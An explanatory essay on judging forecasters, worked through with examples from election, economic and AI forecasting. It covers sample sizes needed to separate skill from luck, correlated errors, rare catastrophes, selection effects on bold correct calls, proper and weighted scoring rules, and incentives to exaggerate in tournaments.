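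Einstein, though, had predicted 0.87 arcseconds in 1911, and he arrived at the doubled value only after finishing the theory. Earlier attempts to measure the bending had failed because of bad weather and the war. If one had succeeded and found 1.75, the final theory would have implied the same number for the same reasons, but outsiders who could not follow the mathematics might have suspected that Einstein had adjusted the theory to fit the measurement. The historian Stephen Brush has argued that physicists gave the bending of starlight no extra weight for being new. The astronomers didn't treat the 1919 result as final either. Dyson and his colleagues went to great lengths to repeat the test at the 1922 eclipse, when, according to the American Physical Society, a team from the Lick Observatory in California got a similar result.

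## How many resolved forecasts are needed to tell skill from luck

If one AI forecaster says 60% and another says 70%, a single result is little evidence about which of them is better. The 1919 eclipse could move opinion in a day because Einstein's theory and Newton's implied clearly different shifts in the apparent positions of stars, whereas these two forecasts are much closer together. An average score over many questions is better evidence, but it still depends partly on which events happened to occur, and that luck takes a long time to even out.

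### A 70% forecaster against a 60% forecaster

Suppose each event in a set has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster always says 70%, and another always says 60%. These are their Brier scores on one question.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Lead of the 70% forecaster | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.01 |

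The better forecaster's expected lead is 0.01 per question, but her actual lead on any one question is either +0.07 or −0.13. The standard deviation of that lead is the difference between the two values, 0.20, times √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Chance variation on one question is therefore about nine times as large as the difference in skill.

Over N independent questions, the expected average lead stays at 0.01, while its standard deviation shrinks to 0.092/√N. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better record, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 230 questions. With fewer questions, the worse forecaster often has the better record. The better forecaster leads only if more than 65% of the events happen, and the chance of that is 65% after ten questions, 78% after 50 and 84% after 100.

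The statistician David Aldous gives the algebra behind the 0.01. If p is the true chance of each event and q the forecast, the expected total score is the sum of p(1 − p) plus the sum of (q − p)². The first sum is the same for everyone. The second is the cost of getting the odds wrong, and squaring makes it small: 0.01 for an error of ten percentage points and 0.0025 for an error of five. The standard deviation falls only by half when the error does. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is always off by d, the number of questions needed is roughly

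N = 2.7 × 4p(1 − p) / d²

So halving the disagreement quadruples the number. Against a rival who says 65%, the 70% forecaster would need about 900 questions.

Having the better record is also a weak standard, because one of two equally good forecasters will usually have it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated how many questions it takes to pass a significance test in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that compares AI forecasting agents with prediction-market prices. If an agent's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points, 348 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score, and an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392. By the same formula, the 70% forecaster would need about 520 questions instead of 230. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard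 questions.

MacKay applied a similar test to his department's 2010 World Cup tournament, which he had won. He calculated that when two forecasters typically differ by ten points, luck stops being a plausible explanation at a lead of about 0.02 over 100 questions. He had won by 0.002 over 64 matches, and the runner-up had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concluded that he had probably been lucky.

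Simulations that use logarithmic scoring give similar results. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared a forecaster who always knew the true probability with others whose forecasts contained random errors. In tournaments of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise, off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so about 24% of the time. A commenter asked whether anyone should care about a difference that 100 questions cannot reveal. The author replied that being consistently off by about ten points does matter. That seems right, since the difference between a 10% and a 20% risk can determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

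### Presidential elections

Forecasters of US presidential elections get one national result every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) worked out how long it would take to learn whether such forecasters are any good. They generously assumed that each forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent.

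One analysis compares a forecaster who picks the winner of US presidential elections 75% of the time, matching FiveThirtyEight's record of three out of four, with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind; otherwise they are tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit. For the same chance, a forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs six elections, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

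Telling two good forecasters apart takes much longer. Grimmer and colleagues assumed the favourite had a true 89% chance of winning every election, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in 2020. A forecaster who always says 89% needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%. To have the same chance against someone who always says 85%, the forecaster needs 2,588 years, or 647 elections. The formula above gives about 660 elections. It takes this long mainly because the two forecasts differ by only four points, which gives the better forecaster an average Brier score advantage of just 0.0016 per election.

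These figures measure how slowly results accumulate and don't depend on how good actual election forecasters are. Grimmer and colleagues accept that readers can rule out implausible forecasts using other evidence, such as the soundness of a forecaster's methods, but they doubt that such evidence can settle disputes between serious ones.

### Forecasts that go wrong together

A presidential election also produces results in 50 states, which looks like a way to collect data faster. But when polls underestimate a candidate in one state, they tend to do so in others, so a forecaster's errors are correlated. Suppose a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and r is the correlation between any two results in the same election. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy as

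Variance = σ²(1 − r) / (N × T) + σ²r / T

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. For one election, the formula rearranges to (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). Independent results would have a variance of σ²/N, so N correlated results carry the information of only

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. However large N becomes, it can't exceed 1/r.

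The same formula applies to someone who forecasts 20 year-end scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If r is 0.5, the 20 forecasts carry as much information as 1.9 independent ones. The last column below shows how long the 70% forecaster, making 20 forecasts a year, would need to collect the equivalent of 230 independent questions, assuming different years are independent.

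| Correlation | 20 forecasts are worth | 1,000 forecasts are worth | Years to reach 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 121 |

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the closest measurements are of AI models' scores rather than forecasters' errors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Zhu also cites Ryan Kearns's work on another leaderboard, where the average correlation was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that a single capability score for each model predicts its benchmark scores well, although some models are better at coding and others at mathematics or vision.

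Forecast errors could be less correlated than this, because forecasters already account for the general trend and may miss for reasons specific to one test. But someone who misjudges the overall pace of progress will tend to err in the same direction on every benchmark. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported that its writer's 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks overall and much too low on AI companies' revenue. That is one person in one year, but it suggests that readers may learn more about a forecaster from a question about revenue than from a sixth question about benchmarks.

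Correlation between questions can also make one lucky guess look like a long run of successes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about US policy in 2025, many of which depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster could assume that one candidate would win and answer every question accordingly. In an extreme case, the election is an even contest, and 20 policies will all be adopted if that candidate wins and none otherwise. A careful forecaster says 50% on each question and a gambler says 90%. If the gambler's candidate wins, multiplying the 20 likelihood ratios of 1.8 gives odds of over 100,000 to 1 in the gambler's favour. But the gambler made only one guess, so the correct ratio is 1.8. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each forecast already takes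 the earlier results into account.

Correlated questions still help separate skill from luck. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. When forecasts were scored on their probabilities for each state, it took 21 elections to reliably distinguish the true model from *The Economist*'s forecast, and 14 to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast. That is far fewer than 647 elections, but it still means waiting 84 and 56 years, even in a simulation where politics never changes.

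### Margins, scores and dates

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who was helping *The Economist* with its forecast, objected in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that comparing forecasters with coin-flippers throws away most of the data. He pointed out that forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, and that it would have been ridiculous to treat the 1984 or 1996 election as a toss-up. Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who had started in 1980 and picked 85% of winners would not be distinguishable from a coin-flipper until 2028. Gelman answered that the evidence for such a forecaster's skill is how close the predicted margins were to the actual ones.

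Vote share can distinguish between two election forecasters better than the winner alone. Suppose one forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote and another expects 50%, both with a standard deviation of two points, and the candidate gets 55%. The win alone favors the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence, while the vote share favors that forecaster by a ratio of about 23, or 4.5 bits. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same uncertainty about vote share leaves much more doubt about the winner when the expected split is 50/50 than when it is 55/45.

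Margins help less when two forecasters nearly agree. If they expect a candidate to win 51% and 52% of the vote, and the first is right on average, she needs 43 elections to have a 95% chance of the better record. Gelman concedes that results can't rank reasonable models, though they can rule out bad ones, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016. The record so far supports him. Grimmer and colleagues found that forecasts based on polls came closer to the actual vote share in 2008 and 2012, while forecasts based on the economy and incumbency came closer in 2016 and 2020. Their average errors over the four elections were 0.9 and 1.0 points, respectively.

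How much information a yes-or-no question loses depends on where its threshold lies. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on health research, describes a case in which splitting a continuous measurement at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding 36% of the data. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* notes that the loss grows as the threshold moves away from the middle. For two forecasters who differ slightly about a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, a threshold two standard deviations from the centre loses 87% of the information. Questions about whether AI will do something astonishing by next year often have thresholds that extreme.

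In the Olympiad bet, both companies' systems only just reached gold. If each had scored one point less, the bet would have gone the other way, although the systems would have been practically as good. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had forecast the number of points instead, one point would hardly have mattered. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 and that the best actual score was 74.5%. Those two figures are more useful than knowing only that the prediction failed.

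Some quantities that look continuous add little information about skill. When Grimmer and colleagues scored forecasts by the squared error in electoral votes, they needed 302 elections to distinguish the true model from *The Economist*'s, compared with 21 when they used state probabilities. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to one candidate, so a small shift in the popular vote can change the electoral vote total by a large amount.

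Scoring by distance doesn't remove correlation either. If r is 0.5, 20 benchmark forecasts scored by distance are worth about three yes-or-no questions with well-placed thresholds, compared with two if the same forecasts are scored yes-or-no. When the forecast is a date, nobody can measure how far off it was until the event happens. Until then, readers know only that the date is later than today, which is weak evidence for choosing between someone who expected 2035 and someone who expected 2050.

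### Rare catastrophes

Waiting for evidence is a bigger problem with catastrophes, because almost all of it arrives at once. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or another large catastrophe, so that one takes 50 years to occur on average. Sempere writes that by then, people who predicted 2% will have a worse track record than people who predicted about 0%.

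A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 0% chance each year has a better record than one who gives it 2%, until a catastrophe happens. Each quiet year adds 0.0004 to the 2% forecaster's total Brier score, where lower is better, and nothing to the 0% forecaster's. After 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, their totals are 0.98 and 1.00, so the 2% forecaster is slightly ahead. Under the log score, the 0% forecaster's total is minus infinity.

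A rival who says 0.2% makes for a fairer comparison.

| What happens | Probability at 2% a year | Probability at 0.2% a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years | 82% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 for 0.2% |
| Fifty quiet years | 36% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 for 0.2% |
| A catastrophe in a given year | 2% | 0.2% | 10 to 1 for 2% |

A quiet decade is very weak evidence that the risk is low, and one catastrophe outweighs about 126 quiet years. If the true risk is 2% a year, a forecaster who says 0.2% has an 82% chance of still being ahead of one who says 2% after ten years. The better forecaster would have to wait about 236 years for a 95% chance of being ahead. Meanwhile, both forecasters and their readers can learn the wrong lesson. Sempere suspects that people who mostly forecast over short periods get used to expecting little change, which serves them well until something large happens.

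An average Brier score can also hide skill at foreseeing rare events. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the toss-ups scores about 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the toss-ups averages about 0.10, which is the better score. If the rare events are disasters, most people would rather have had the first forecaster's advice.

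A catastrophe is strong evidence about the yearly risk, so a large change of opinion after one can be correct. A catastrophe in a given year is 10 times as likely if the yearly risk is 2% as it is if the risk is 0.2%. Someone who had good reason to favour the lower figure by 50 to 1 should therefore still favour it by 5 to 1 afterwards, since even a risk of 0.2% a year produces a catastrophe in about one decade out of 50. People can also easily overlook that the catastrophe supports the forecaster who said 2%, because that forecast was so low. The people who read about the volcano trusted the expert less after an event the expert had given a 20% chance happened, and they would probably treat a 2% forecast no better.

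The more serious mistake is to score only the year of the catastrophe. Suppose a third forecaster says 50% every year. After ten quiet years, the 50% forecaster is behind the 2% forecaster by about 840 to 1. When the catastrophe comes in the eleventh year, the 50% forecast beats the 2% forecast by 25 to 1, but the 50% forecaster is still behind by more than 30 to 1 overall. Readers who first hear of both forecasters that week will know only about the eleventh-year result.

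## Why a correct call on a rare event can point to a poor forecaster

Forecasters like the one who said 50% every year are more common among people who correctly predicted a catastrophe than among forecasters in general. Denrell and Fang (2010) explain why in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*. They show that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a product becoming a huge hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability, because poor forecasters are more likely to predict extreme events.

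### Overreacting to noisy signals

Forecasters see evidence about an outcome, but the evidence is noisy. A small model captures the argument, with numbers that are only an illustration. Call the outcome Y and the forecaster's evidence S, where

S = Y + noise

Suppose Y follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. A very high signal is then usually high partly by luck, so a careful forecaster shrinks it towards the average:

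Forecast = w × S, where w = variance of Y / (variance of Y + variance of noise)

Here w is 1/3. If the signal is 3, the careful forecaster predicts 1. A forecaster who overreacts takes the signal at face value and predicts 3. An outcome counts as extreme if it falls in the top 5%, which means Y is above 1.64.

| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| How often she predicts an extreme outcome | 0.2% | 17% |
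| Share of extreme outcomes she predicts | 2.5% | 61% |
| Share of her extreme predictions that come true | 58% | 18% |
| Mean squared error, all outcomes | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Mean squared error, extreme outcomes only | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The overreacting forecaster's average squared error is three times as large as the careful forecaster's, yet she predicts 24 times as many of the extreme outcomes. If half of all forecasters are careful and half overreact, about 96% of those who correctly predict an extreme outcome overreact. A reader who initially thought a forecaster equally likely to be either type should therefore trust her less after a correct call of this kind.

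The model assumes that some people overreact to weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, supports this assumption with evidence from abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. It also found that people underreacted to strong evidence. So overreaction should be most common where signals are noisy, which is also where a correct bold forecast is most misleading.

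Denrell and Fang report that two laboratory experiments were consistent with their model. In a Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said personality seemed to lead people to make wild predictions in the lab. According to the magazine, observers remember people for wild bets that pay off, even though those people are on average the worst predictors.

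### The economists in The Wall Street Journal

The field evidence comes from a *Wall Street Journal* survey that asked about 50 economists every six months to forecast inflation, unemployment and other figures. Denrell and Fang used its forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 (RealClearMarkets, *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?*, 2011). They called an outcome extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, and looked for the economists who had best predicted such outcomes.

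One economist made six correct extreme calls, more than any other, but had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The most accurate economists stayed closest to conventional wisdom. According to a critical post on the blog Daily Speculations, the correlation between economists' scores for extreme calls and their average errors was 0.53.

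Sung Won Sohn's forecast was the closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data. He was one of the few who had predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and he credited an intuition he formed after visiting a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Those rankings suggest that such intuitions are not a reliable way to forecast. Like his one success, though, they are weak evidence, because an economist would finish 43rd or lower twice in a row about 6% of the time if the rankings were pure luck.

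The critic at Daily Speculations objects that the result follows from how the measure is defined, because people who often stray far from the average will have large errors. Denrell and Fang are arguing something close to this. Correct extreme calls reduce a forecaster's average error, so if people with more of them still have a larger average error, their other forecasts must have been worse.

The critic's complaint about the short period is stronger. The economists all forecast the same economy over the same three years, so their errors were correlated and the panel provides far fewer than 50 independent tests. The 20% rule can also count mild disagreement as extreme. When short-term US interest rates were near 1%, as in 2003, an economist who forecast 1.25% while the others averaged 1% counted as extreme.

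Forecasters may make bold predictions for reasons other than poor judgment. Denrell chose this survey because he thought its economists, unlike sports commentators on television, had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), a study of the same panel, cites research suggesting that professional forecasters may have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy would justify. Some of the economists with bad records may therefore have had better judgment than their published forecasts suggest, but a reader who has only those forecasts should still discount them.

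### When a bold hit is a good sign

Denrell's claim in the interview was stronger than the model's result. He said that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" and that even two of them are more likely to be a fluke. Whether that is true depends on how much luck affects results in the field, as his own comparison between running and trading shows. An unskilled trader can have a spectacular year by luck, but no outsider wins the Olympic 100 metres that way.

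In the model, a correct call on an extreme outcome is only weak evidence of overreaction when there is little noise. If the variance of the noise is 0.1 instead of 2, the careful forecaster predicts 68% of extreme outcomes and the overreacting forecaster predicts 81%. A correct call is then only 1.2 times as likely to come from the overreacting forecaster.

A correct call on a rare event can also come from private information. Suppose most forecasters have the noisy signal, but one has the clear signal and weighs it properly. She predicts 68% of extreme outcomes, slightly more than someone who overreacts to the noisy signal. Readers can't tell the two apart from one correct call, but they can from false alarms, because 80% of the informed forecaster's extreme predictions come true, compared with 18% of the other's. Someone at an AI company who has seen results from an unreleased model may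 have a clear signal. To judge that person's correct call, it helps to know what else they have predicted and whether the outcome depended on anything insiders could have known.

Forecasters can also be impressive without making bold predictions. When the interviewer mentioned Nate Silver, who had correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the latest presidential election, Denrell called him a good predictor. Silver had mostly said what many others were saying, but more precisely.

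### The forecaster's dilemma

A reader can make the same mistake in choosing which forecasts to score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public often evaluates forecasts only after an extreme event. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, economists who had predicted it gained a lot of attention and a reputation for superior foresight, but nobody held a similar review after an uneventful year.

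Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening in each of 100 cases, and happens in five of them. One forecaster says 5% every time and another says 60% every time. Neither can tell which cases will end in disaster. Their Brier scores are as follows.

| Cases scored | Always says 5% | Always says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.0475 | 0.35 |
| The 95 without a disaster | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| The 5 disasters | 0.90 | 0.16 |

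The forecaster who says 5% does far better over all the cases, even though the one who says 60% looks much more skilful on the disasters alone. Each disaster favours the 60% forecast by a likelihood ratio of 12, but any three quiet cases together outweigh it, and there are 19 quiet cases for every disaster.

If forecasters are judged only on the disasters that happen, their best strategy is to predict disaster with 100% probability every time. They therefore face a dilemma, because they can either be honest and look bad after a disaster or exaggerate and look good. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this incentive for a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis for the coming year. People ignore the forecast while the economy does well, but the doomsayer benefits greatly if a crisis comes. Someone who announces every January that AI progress is about to stall,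 or about to explode, can benefit in the same way.

Giving disasters extra weight also distorts forecasts. If a disaster counts k times as much as a quiet case, a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by reporting

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 10, a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting 34%. The Brier score is normally proper, but not when its weight depends on the outcome.

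Lerch and colleagues also simulated the problem with 10,000 outcomes. Their "perfect" forecaster has the same information as the careful forecaster in the model above and uses it correctly. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average and always predicts 0. An "extremist" deliberately gets the forecast wrong by adding 2.5 to the perfect one.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
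|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's errors were about ten times as large as the perfect forecaster's overall, but on the highest outcomes they were the smallest of the three forecasters'. The same reversal occurred when the forecasters gave full probability distributions instead of single numbers. It disappeared when the available information predicted the outcome closely, because the perfect forecaster could then predict most of the extremes.

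The reversal also occurs with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation each quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, the best was a model whose parameters and typical shock size could change over time. It beat a simpler version with fixed parameters on both growth and inflation. When they scored only quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, about a tenth of the total, the simpler version did better. For inflation, all four models even appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. With only about ten quarters in each group, chance could explain some of this, but the simulation shows that the reversal can also occur in large samples.

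### Scoring extreme events fairly

The simplest remedy is to score every forecast. A reader who wants to focus on extremes can also select cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. Lerch and colleagues show that selecting by forecast is safe, because when a good forecaster says 60%, the event should happen about 60% of the time. To judge someone who has made dramatic claims about AI, a reader should collect all of those claims and count how many came true. Starting from a list of dramatic events and looking for people who predicted them would again favor people who predict such events too often.

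Statisticians have also developed proper weighted scoring rules, which emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability distribution for next quarter's inflation. For any threshold z, the distribution implies a probability F(z) that inflation will be no higher than z, and that probability has a Brier score. One weighted rule adds up these scores over all thresholds:

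Score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − I(z))² dz

Here I(z) is 1 if inflation turned out no higher than z and 0 otherwise, and w(z) is the weight on that threshold. To focus on high inflation, the scorer gives weight only to high thresholds. The weights depend on the questions, not the outcome, so the score stays proper. A forecaster who keeps predicting very high inflation loses points in every quarter without high inflation.

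In the simulation, this rule ranked the perfect forecaster first again, with a score of 0.018 against 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. In the economic data, it gave rankings similar to those from ordinary scores over all quarters. The rule makes an extremist easy to identify, but the small gap between the perfect and unconditional forecasters suggests that it may be hard to tell two sensible forecasters apart with it.

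Lerch and colleagues found that weighted rules were generally no better than ordinary scores at identifying the better of two forecasts. If one of the forecasts is exactly right, then by the Neyman-Pearson lemma the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio over all the data, which amounts to comparing their total log scores. A weighted rule discards some of that evidence. And if nothing extreme happens during the test, the rule favours whoever gave extremes the lowest probability, as happened to Sempere's forecasters during the long wait for a pandemic.

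In reply, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that these rules can still be useful to someone who cares only about one range of outcomes, because an ordinary score can hide that a forecast is good in that range and poor elsewhere. This defence is fair for a bank that worries only about large losses. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts given as single numbers, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since provided one.

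### Misses and false alarms

Accuracy scores ignore what errors cost. Suppose each disaster in the 100 cases above costs 100, and a precaution that costs 5 would prevent it. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 5/100, or 5%.

One forecaster raises 30 alarms, of which 25 are false and five correctly warn of all five disasters. Another raises only two, and both are correct. Acting on the first forecaster's alarms costs 30 × 5, or 150. Acting on the second's costs 10 for the precautions and 300 for the three missed disasters, or 310 in total. Ignoring both forecasters costs 500. The first forecaster's warnings are more useful even though five out of six are wrong, because each one raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 17%.

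This is not a defense of the forecaster who says 60% every time. Acting on that forecast means taking the precaution in all 100 cases, which costs 500, the same as ignoring the forecast. Frequent warnings are worth heeding only if they come more often before disasters than at other times and precautions are cheap enough.

Even a useful alarm may add no information to a careful forecast. In the model of noisy signals, both forecasters see the same evidence, and whenever the overreacting forecaster predicts an extreme outcome, the careful one gives it at least a 9% chance. Someone for whom a 9% chance is enough reason to act can therefore take the same precautions by following the careful forecaster. The overreacting forecaster is more useful only to people who ignore 9% chances and wait for a definite warning.

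In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock considers a similar defence of bold experts, that they may reasonably accept many false alarms if failing to foresee a war or a collapse is much worse than predicting one that never comes. The defence applies to "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it widely. They tended to make overly extreme predictions and were less accurate than "foxes", who know many little things. Experts who received more media attention were also less accurate.

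This defence justifies warning about an improbable event, but not calling it probable. If an AI forecaster believes the chance of disaster is 5% but says 40% because the stakes are high, readers who also weigh the stakes will count them twice. The forecaster could instead say "5%, and that is enough to act on", which gives a usable number to readers who disagree about the downsides of acting. The defence is more convincing for hedgehogs whose alarms come before real trouble more often than chance would predict, and checking that requires counting their false alarms as well as their hits.

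### One miss after saying 5%

The same reasoning is grounds for not blaming careful forecasters too much when they miss a rare event. Denrell mentions people who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. He thinks their predictions were probably sensible given the evidence at the time, but people went back to them after the musicians had succeeded, when the predictions looked foolish.

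Among 20 independent events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance, at least one will happen 64% of the time. Suppose a reader suspects that a forecaster is overconfident, and that the events she calls 5% likely happen 15% of the time. If one of them happens, that event favours overconfidence by 3 to 1. But if the other 19 did not happen, the full set favours good calibration by nearly 3 to 1. A reader who sees only the miss will wrongly conclude that she is overconfident, when her full record suggests she is well calibrated.

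Courts can make this mistake too. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, in a case about the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which an earlier ruling had reduced to two years.

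When an event happens, "I only said it was unlikely" is a weaker excuse the lower the probability the forecaster gave. If a forecaster gave an event a 0.1% chance and it happened, that outcome was 50 times as likely if such events really happen 5% of the time than if the 0.1% forecast was right. It would take nearly 80 other 0.1% forecasts, all for events that did not happen, to offset that one miss.

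## How selection decides which forecasters are remembered

Readers can overlook whole forecasters as well as a forecaster's misses. Suppose 1,000 people with no skill at predicting AI each have a 1% chance of making a certain striking call. About ten of them will make it, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. Those ten will get the interviews, while the other 990 will have no reason to remind anyone of what they said. Someone who draws conclusions about forecasting from the ten who are still visible after the event, and ignores those who dropped from view, is showing survivorship bias.

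### Why the number who tried matters

Suppose ten skilled people join the 1,000 guessers, and each skilled person has a 20% chance of making the same call. About two of them succeed, along with ten guessers, so the chance that a successful forecaster is skilled is 2 in 12, or 17%. If only 50 guessers had tried, an average of 0.5 would succeed, and the chance would be 2 in 2.5, or 80%. In both cases, a skilled person is 20 times as likely as a guesser to make the call. The results differ because skill is rarer in the larger group, and a reader who sees only the successful forecaster cannot know how rare skill was among the people who tried.

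Usually nobody knows how many of the people who tried were skilled, and the best way to find out is to compare hits with attempts. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, guessing produces ten hits in 1,000 attempts on average, but it would produce ten hits in 50 attempts less than once in ten billion times.

If a successful forecaster from the pool of 1,000 guessers gets a second, equally hard call right, the chance that she is skilled rises from 17% to 80%.

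After an event, it is hard to count how many forecasts people made about it. Paleka and colleagues note that news articles mostly cover things that happened and seldom mention dull events that didn't. Someone searching old news for AI predictions will have a similar problem, because journalists have more reason to return to a prediction that came true.

### Who wins a large tournament

The winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the best forecasters, even though every entrant is counted. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%, and each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low. That amount ranged evenly from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

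In contests between two people, a contestant whose errors were five points smaller than the rival's had about a 75% chance of scoring better, and one whose errors were ten points smaller had about a 90% chance. But in the full tournament of 300, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

For example, if every question is a fair coin toss, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always gets a total Brier score of exactly 25 over 100 questions. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random expects a worse score, 26, but luck moves that score up or down by about one point. She therefore has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, and if 100 such contestants enter, about 15 of them will. The best forecasters give nearly identical answers and get nearly identical scores, so they have few chances to be lucky.

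The top contestants fail completely only when some of them are almost exactly right. When Aldous made even the best contestant wrong by 5, 10 or 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win than worse ones, though the winners were still less concentrated at the top than one might expect. This milder result is more relevant to AI forecasting, because no one knows the true probability of an AI milestone to within a few points. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so one of them is less likely to get closer to the right answers by luck.

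There is also evidence that real tournaments find skill. Aldous quotes research on superforecasters, who stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two more years after organisers selected them. If luck had explained most of their first success, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

### Why contestants exaggerate

Unlike Aldous's contestants, who win by accident, real contestants can take risks on purpose. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) explains that if only first place earns a prize, predicting something surprising can improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because everyone else will have predicted the likely outcome. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" by weighing the chance of being right against the number of competitors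 making similar predictions.

Paleka and colleagues show why staking every answer on one guess can work. A hidden coin toss decides whether all later flips have a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. One contestant bets that the flips favour heads and always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and an honest one says 1/2. Using natural logs, where closer to zero is better, the expected score per flip is −0.64 for the contestant who guessed correctly, −0.69 for the honest one, and −0.87 for the one who guessed wrong.

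| Contestant | Toss favours heads | Toss favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always says 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always says 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest contestant has the best average score but, with enough flips, almost always finishes second to whichever gambler guessed the hidden toss correctly. In AI, the hidden toss might be whether models keep improving as companies spend more on them, since the answers to many other questions depend on that.

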